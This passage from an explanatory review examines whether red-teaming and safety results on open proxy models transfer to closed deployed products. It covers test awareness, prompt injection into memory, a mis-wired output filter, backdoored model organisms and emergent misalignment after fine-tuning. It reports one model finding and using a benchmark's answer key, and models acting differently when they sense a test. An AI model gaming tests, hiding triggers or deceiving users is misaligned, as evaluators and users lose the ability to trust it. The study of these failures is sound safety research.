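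Smaller open models may miss even more. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave a similar task to 37 open models with up to 32 billion parameters, and the best scored 0.71. Several of the better models relied so heavily on format that they fell to about chance when real-use content appeared in test-like formatting, or test-like content in real-use formatting.

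Even if Larch and Heron both recognize a test, their behavior may change in different ways. Nayan and colleagues gave 35 open models 200 harmful requests with different descriptions of the situation added. Average compliance was 18 percent with no description, 12 percent when the models were told the situation was real, and 13 percent when they were told a grader would assess the answer. Calling the situation hypothetical hardly changed the average but raised compliance by 30 percentage points on one Qwen model. Since the "real" and "graded" descriptions had similar effects, the models may have become more cautious because of the added warning rather than because they recognized a test.

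Measuring test recognition on Larch won't settle the matter either. Li and colleagues found that questions that elicited recognition in one model could perform little better than chance on another. Their method also doesn't measure whether a model identifies a test unprompted, only whether it can when asked.

A model's ability to recognize tests is probably a smaller problem for replaying jailbreaks than for testing agents. A criminal can send Heron the same text as a tester, so any clue in the text is present in both cases. Agent tests often use a simulated inbox or computer network, and Heron might detect flaws in the simulation that Larch misses.

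### Weaknesses that only the product has

Filters and monitoring make a product harder to attack than its model, but other features can make it easier. A deployed system like Heron has tools, memory and connected data that a bare open model like Larch lacks, so finding no vulnerabilities in Larch doesn't show that Heron has none.

Web access is one example. Vishwarupe and colleagues describe how Claude Opus 4.6, during a test of web research, worked out which benchmark it was taking, found the answer key and used it. Without web access, the model could still have guessed that it was being tested, but it couldn't have looked up the answers.

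Tools can also cause harm when nobody is attacking the system. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) studies computer-use agents that do something harmful in response to a harmless request. A tester who only checks whether Larch refuses harmful requests would miss this. Testing for it is expensive. One set of 60 trials cost $929, of which $862 was for running the agent.

If a prompt injection gets Heron to save an instruction to memory, Heron might follow it in a later conversation, after the user has closed the document that contained it. Larch, run without memory, starts each conversation afresh. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that memory could also make a chatbot more likely to reinforce delusions, but they couldn't test this because they used ChatGPT's temporary chats.

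Safeguards can be faulty. In Anthropic's red-teaming program, one participant seemed to have found a jailbreak that worked on every forbidden question. Sharma and colleagues traced the result to a mistake in how Anthropic had connected the output filter. The filter correctly flagged the answers, but the system then released up to 128 more tokens (short pieces of text). Testing an open model or the filter alone would not have revealed this mistake.

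A tester can give Larch tools, a memory and some documents, which may reveal weaknesses common to many such systems. But Heron's permissions, connections and software faults are specific to Heron, so someone has to test the product itself to find them.

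## Whether explanations and induced behaviors carry over

Red-teamers also use open models to work out why a model fails, and to study how models behave after being trained to misbehave. Replaying text on Heron can't confirm either kind of finding. Testing an explanation found on Larch requires some way to measure what causes Heron's answers, and testing an induced behavior requires permission to train Heron.

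### Measuring whether an explanation carries over

In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) studied 11 models from the Qwen, Llama, GPT and Gemini families. They call the proxy a surrogate and define its fidelity as how closely a measurement on it matches one on the target. They compared the models' answers, the parts of the input that drove those answers, and what happened inside the models.

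Their main test was BoolQ, a set of 3,270 true-or-false questions, each with a passage that contains the evidence. Some interfaces to closed models disclose how probable each likely next word is, so the researchers could calculate the log-odds of an answer without seeing the model's internals:

log-odds = ln(probability of "true") − ln(probability of "false")

Log-odds of 3 mean the model is about 20 times as likely to answer "true" as "false", and log-odds of −3 mean the reverse. The researchers measured agreement with r², the squared correlation.

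Prediction fidelity is the r² between the two models' log-odds. Here is an invented example in which Larch and Heron both answer six questions correctly:

| Correct answer | Larch's log-odds | Heron's log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| True | 1 | 4 |
| True | 2 | 1 |
| True | 3 | 4 |
| False | −1 | −4 |
| False | −2 | −1 |
| False | −3 | −4 |

The r² is 0.70, so prediction fidelity is fairly high.

Attribution fidelity measures how closely two models agree on which parts of the input matter. The researchers deleted one sentence at a time, recorded how much each model's log-odds changed, and calculated the r² between the two sets of changes. They also examined attention, the weights that determine how much a model draws on each earlier piece of text. The next table covers a three-sentence passage and includes Alder, the second invented open model, because nobody outside the company can read Heron's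 attention.

| Sentence | Fall in Larch's log-odds when deleted | Fall in Heron's log-odds when deleted | Larch's attention | Alder's attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 0 | 20% | 22% |
| Second | 0 | 0 | 40% | 38% |
| Third | 1 | 3 | 30% | 30% |

(The remaining attention goes to the question.) Larch's answer depends mostly on the first sentence and Heron's only on the third, and attribution fidelity is 0. Mechanistic fidelity compares the internals of two open models. For attention it is 1 here, because Larch's and Alder's weights rise and fall together. Cross-level fidelity compares the proxy's internals with the target's changes in log-odds. Larch's attention has an r² of 0 with Heron's changes, so it doesn't indicate what Heron's answer depends on.

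The real results followed much the same pattern, though less starkly. These are medians across pairs of models:

| What the researchers compared | Two open models | Open proxy, closed target |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Importance of each part of the input | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Attention | 0.90 | – |
| Size of the internal change after a deletion | 0.84 | – |
| How far that change points toward "true" or "false" | 0.20 | – |
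| Proxy's attention and target's input importance | Under 0.01 | Under 0.01 |

Random variation explains little of the gap between 0.40 and 1. When Chlenski and colleagues ran every model five more times, the results were consistent enough to allow an r² of at least 0.91 for any pair of models. Deleting single words instead of sentences lowered the median for input importance across all pairs from 0.45 to 0.17.

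Attention correlates poorly with input importance partly because attention weights are never negative and therefore can't indicate whether a deletion raises or lowers the log-odds. But even when the researchers compared only the sizes of the changes, average attention had a low r² of 0.20 with input importance. So showing that two open models attend to the same part of a jailbreak is weak evidence about what makes the jailbreak work on Heron.

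Only three of the six "closed" targets, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, were proprietary. The other three were large Llama models, which are open-weight, but the researchers ran them through an outside service because they lacked the computing power.

#### When both models are right

The gap between 0.67 and 0.40 seems to show that models often reach the same answer for different reasons. A closer look at the questions that both models answered correctly changes that picture. For all pairs of models, the medians on these questions were:

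| Questions both models answered correctly | Agreement on answers | Agreement on input importance |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.88 | 0.59 |
| Correct answer is "true" | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Correct answer is "false" | 0.20 | 0.51 |

The order reverses when the questions all have the same correct answer. In the invented log-odds for Larch and Heron, the r² is 0.70 across all six questions but 0 across the three whose answer is "true". Both models' log-odds separate the true questions from the false ones, but the true questions with the highest log-odds in one model don't tend to have the highest in the other. Prediction fidelity mostly measures agreement on which questions are true and which are false. Input importance is less affected by that agreement because it measures changes in log-odds, which largely cancel out the difference between the two answers.

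When two models are both right, the same input sentences tend to influence both answers, although an r² of 0.5 or 0.6 still leaves a lot of disagreement. Prediction fidelity is still useful for choosing a proxy, because the pairs that agreed most on answers were nearly always the ones that agreed most on input importance (rank correlation 0.94).

#### When the proxy's explanation is most reliable

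A tester can also predict, without access to the target, which of a proxy's explanations are likely to hold for it. Chlenski and colleagues used Qwen 2.5 14B as a proxy for GPT-4o and ranked the questions by how strongly Qwen's answer depended on a single sentence. Qwen's most important sentence was also GPT-4o's for 82 percent of the questions in the top third and 47 percent of the rest. In the top third, guessing would have found GPT-4o's most important sentence 29 percent of the time, and picking the sentence that shared the most words with the question would have found it 63 percent of the time. The ranking worked about as well for the other five closed targets. Ranking by Qwen's confidence instead didn't help.

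Red-teamers mostly want to explain failures, though, and the proxy was worse at that. When a closed target answered wrongly and Qwen answered correctly, the two had the same most important sentence only 40 to 49 percent of the time, even in the top third. When both gave the same wrong answer, they had it in common 66 to 80 percent of the time. An explanation of why Larch resists an attack is therefore probably a poor guide to why Heron fails, and a tester should confirm that both models fail before using one to explain the other.

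Hidden instructions could make transfer harder. In a separate test with 400 questions, the researchers changed the instructions given to every model and measured how each model's log-odds shifted. The shifts were only weakly correlated between models, with an average pairwise r² of 0.09.

All these results come from ordinary reading and reasoning tests with a fixed set of answers. None involved refusals, jailbreaks or long replies. Deleting a sentence shows what an answer depends on, but not how the model computes it. The study left out the Claude and GPT-5 families because their interfaces don't provide probabilities. A tester could still adapt the method to them by deleting parts of a jailbreak one at a time, sending each version many times, and comparing how the compliance rate changes on Larch and Heron.

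### Models deliberately given a bad trait

Researchers sometimes study a trait that ordinary models seldom show, such as a hidden goal or a habit of misbehaving when a secret trigger word appears, by training an open model to have it. They call the result a model organism, much as biologists breed a mouse with a human disease. They often use model organisms to test interpretability tools, which examine a model's internals to try to detect what it has learned. Since the researchers know what they planted, they can check whether a tool finds it.

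In October 2026, Wang, Bau and Wallace, in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, argued that researchers had been checking little more than whether the trait was there. They proposed three criteria, each of which compares the organism with the model it started from:

- The trait is present. The organism should show it reliably when the trigger appears and rarely when it doesn't.
- Its general abilities have survived. It should do about as well as the original on a test of knowledge and a test of conversation.
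- Its output is natural. Given the two models' reasoning on the same math problems, a judge should do no better than chance at telling which came from the organism. The difference between the two models' activations on ordinary text shouldn't reveal the planted trait either.

Wang and colleagues reviewed 11 earlier works. All 11 reported how often the trait appeared, but only four fully reported whether the model had kept its knowledge. None fully measured the quality of ordinary conversation. One measured whether the model's reasoning looked natural, and another measured whether its activations did.

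They then retested two published collections. One consisted of small Gemma models with a hidden rule for decisions such as whether to buy a car. The 80 models they sampled kept 86 percent of the original model's score for conversation and 47 percent of its score for natural reasoning. Some could no longer explain their decisions because their developers had trained them to answer only yes or no. Retraining the same 80 models with preference optimization recovered much of the lost performance.

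This damage can distort conclusions about the tools. Among 19 organisms in the second collection, the logit lens, which translates a model's activations into the words they most favor, worked better on those that had kept more of their knowledge (rank correlation 0.76). Someone who tested it only on damaged organisms would underrate it. Unnatural activations can have the opposite effect by making a planted trait too easy to find.

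Wang and colleagues recommend preference optimization over imitating example answers, and they warn against routinely adding ordinary conversations to the training data. They also suggest blending the trained model with the original:

new weight = (1 − q) × original weight + q × trained weight

If a weight was 0.2 in the original and 0.6 after training, setting q to 0.5 gives 0.4. A lower q preserves more of the original model but weakens the trait, so researchers have to find a value that keeps enough of both.

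An organism that meets all three criteria is a believable version of Larch with a planted flaw, but it may not be a good proxy for Heron, because the criteria compare it only with the open model it came from. Heron might have acquired the same flaw gradually, from millions of varied examples, and might store it differently. The two collections contained models with only one or two billion parameters, so the results may not hold for organisms made from much larger models.

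### Emergent misalignment in open and closed models

Emergent misalignment is one of the few induced behaviors that researchers have studied in both open and closed models. It occurs when training on a narrow bad task makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. Outsiders could test for it in closed models because OpenAI sells a service that trains its models on a customer's data without releasing the weights.

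In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers 20 percent of the time on eight selected questions unrelated to code, compared with none before training. The rate was about 50 percent for GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models.

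Training on secure code didn't have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class. Betley and colleagues therefore think the apparent intent behind the answers matters, as well as their content. Models they trained to stop refusing harmful requests didn't become broadly misaligned either, so this is a different problem from jailbreaking.

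#### Would open models have predicted it?

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters. They trained each open model twice on insecure code and twice on secure code, then asked each version to complete 240 neutral sentences. A judge scored the completions from 0 to 10. They subtracted the insecure version's score from the secure version's to separate the effect of the bad code from any harm caused by further training itself.

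GPT-4o became misaligned again, with a gap of 2.4 points. Only two of the 12 open models became misaligned in both runs: DeepSeek-V3.1, with an average gap of 3.7 points, and Qwen3-235B, with 1.1. Three others did so in one run. GPT-4o's gap fell between those of these two large open models, but a tester who had used only the smaller open models would probably have concluded that insecure code was harmless.

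Bad medical advice, by contrast, made all 12 tested models significantly more misaligned. Schreiber and Goldstein suggest this is because reckless advice about patients is closer than insecure code to the harms in the test sentences.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tested eight open models with 13 sets of training data, covering flaws such as insecure code, false financial advice and flattery. They tracked eight kinds of bad behavior separately and measured each as a share of the room it had to increase:

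change = (rate after training − rate before) ÷ (1 − rate before)

If deception rises from 20 to 60 percent, for example, the normalized change is 0.4 ÷ 0.8, or 0.5. The average across behaviors and training sets ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B.

| Models | Training data | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (closed) | Insecure code | Eight selected questions | 20% misaligned |
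| GPT-4.1 (closed) | Insecure code | Eight selected questions | About 50% misaligned |
| Eight open models, 4 to 70 billion parameters | Insecure code | Eight selected questions | 0% misaligned on average |
| 12 open models, 4 to 671 billion parameters | Insecure code | 240 sentences | Misaligned in both runs: 2 of 12 |
| 12 models | Bad medical advice | 240 sentences | Misaligned: 12 of 12 |

Insecure code did affect the eight open models, despite the zero. It increased discrimination by 0.18 on the broader test, but the effect didn't show up on the eight questions, which Betley and colleagues had selected from a larger set. The choice of questions also affects the closed-model results. Schreiber and Goldstein point out that the rate in the original study was 20 percent on the selected eight but 6 percent on 48 questions chosen in advance.

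The requested answer format also affects how much misalignment appears. When Betley and colleagues asked for answers written as code, misalignment rose in every model trained on insecure code, including some that had seemed unaffected. A model that looks safe on one set of questions may therefore still be misaligned.

#### Does size explain the difference?

Schreiber and Goldstein found that larger models became more misaligned, with a correlation of 0.67 for insecure code and 0.90 for medical advice. They note that most of the insecure-code correlation comes from models above 200 billion parameters. There were only four of these, including GPT-4o, whose size is an outside estimate. Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship between size and misalignment. Both studies could be right about insecure code, because the largest model in the Domingues study had only 70 billion parameters.

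Other features of these models could also explain the differences. Qwen3.8-27B barely changed, possibly because the training method adjusted only some parts of its unusual design. Ministral's high score may partly reflect lost ability, since it also did almost 7 percentage points worse on general tests. Wang and colleagues want researchers to measure this kind of damage in model organisms.

Models that give misaligned answers at the same overall rate can still misbehave in different ways. Domingues and colleagues found 1,317 pairs of trained models with identical rates on the original eight questions. In 68 percent of these pairs, at least one kind of behavior differed by more than 0.20. For example, if Larch and Heron both gave misaligned answers 10 percent of the time, Larch might mostly deceive its users while Heron mostly discriminated against them.

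#### Do the remedy and the explanation carry over?

A remedy from open models seems to carry over in part to GPT-4o. In five of seven cases of misalignment from insecure code, Schreiber and Goldstein could prevent it by stopping the training early, when the model had already learned at least 90 percent of the task. Betley and colleagues had been less hopeful, after finding no simple point at which to stop training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. Schreiber and Goldstein couldn't test early stopping on GPT-4o because OpenAI's service doesn't provide the intermediate versions, so they made each training step much smaller instead. This removed 76 percent of the misalignment gap and kept 98 percent of the task performance. Although the remedy is different, the result fits their idea that misalignment comes from training for too long or too hard.

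The explanation also has support from both sides. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) attributes emergent misalignment to a "misaligned persona", a pattern of activity associated with badly behaved characters. Training on wrong answers strengthens this pattern. A later OpenAI post, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, adds that the training also weakens some other patterns, and that reactivating them can make a misaligned model behave well again.

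*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found that training four open-weight models on bad data strengthened patterns related to deception, manipulation and sarcasm, and weakened ones related to safety and to being an assistant. Strengthening a single pattern in a well-behaved model produced misaligned answers up to 62 percent of the time, and adjusting such patterns returned misaligned models nearly to normal.

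This is better evidence of construct validity than testers usually have, because OpenAI can inspect its own models and both groups changed the activations to see what happened. The evidence still depends on how researchers label these patterns, and two patterns that both groups would label deceptive could respond to different inputs.

### Validity threats when the real experiment is too expensive

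AI developers face a similar problem when they want to know how a change in training would affect a model that they can afford to train only once. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, set out what can go wrong when researchers use a cheaper experiment. They define the effect of a change for a particular training recipe:

effect = average outcome with the change − average outcome without it

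Suppose bad medical data raises the rate of harmful answers from 2 to 12 percent on Larch and from 1 to 4 percent on Heron. The effect is 10 percentage points on Larch and 3 on Heron. König and colleagues distinguish four questions about such a result:

- Statistical validity: did the researchers run enough tests to estimate Larch's 10 points reliably?
- Internal validity: did the medical data cause the increase?
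- External validity: does the effect on Larch hold for Heron?
- Construct validity: do the training and the test represent what the researchers want to know about? (This is broader than asking whether two models fail for the same reason.)

The main threat to proxy-model findings is external validity, meaning whether they hold for the target. Some researchers use "proxy model" to mean a smaller version of the target trained by the same recipe, and even these can mislead. One team accurately predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from models trained with a thousandth of the computing power, but such forecasts often fail when the training data changes. Small models also can't reveal a behavior that appears only above a certain size, which may be true of emergent misalignment from insecure code. Larch and Heron come from different developers with different recipes, so predicting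 one's behavior from the other's is harder still.

Researchers have to test the target, or at least models more like it than the proxies, to learn whether the effect carries over.

Replacing the treatment causes a different problem. Privacy researchers often train a finished model on private data several times to estimate how much it would have memorized if the data had been in its original training. This overestimates leakage, because models tend to forget examples seen only once, early in training. Model organisms have the same weakness when a short burst of extra training replaces the process through which a trait would normally develop. A study that uses an organism made from Larch to learn about Heron replaces both the model and the treatment, and König and colleagues warn that such problems accumulate.

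They are also wary of comparing published models to find out what causes a difference between them. Newer models, for instance, often have both new designs and training data better suited to the tests, so a better score doesn't show which was responsible. The same objection applies to the link between size and emergent misalignment, because Schreiber and Goldstein controlled what they trained each model on, but not its size or its developer's earlier training.

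König and colleagues suggest several remedies:

- Run the full experiment in at least some cases and check whether the cheaper one predicted the result.
- Keep track across many studies of which kinds of result extrapolate and which don't.
- Look for a theory that explains why a result should extrapolate.
- Publish training recipes in full, as open-science projects such as Marin do.
- Combine methods that have different weaknesses, and claim no more than the remaining threats allow.

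Research on emergent misalignment shows that outsiders can sometimes afford to repeat an experiment on the closed model itself. Paid training services let them run the same experiment on GPT-4o as on open models, and the results showed which open models would have been misleading guides to GPT-4o. Publishing training recipes would help where outsiders can't run such tests, but developers of closed models often keep even the number of parameters secret.
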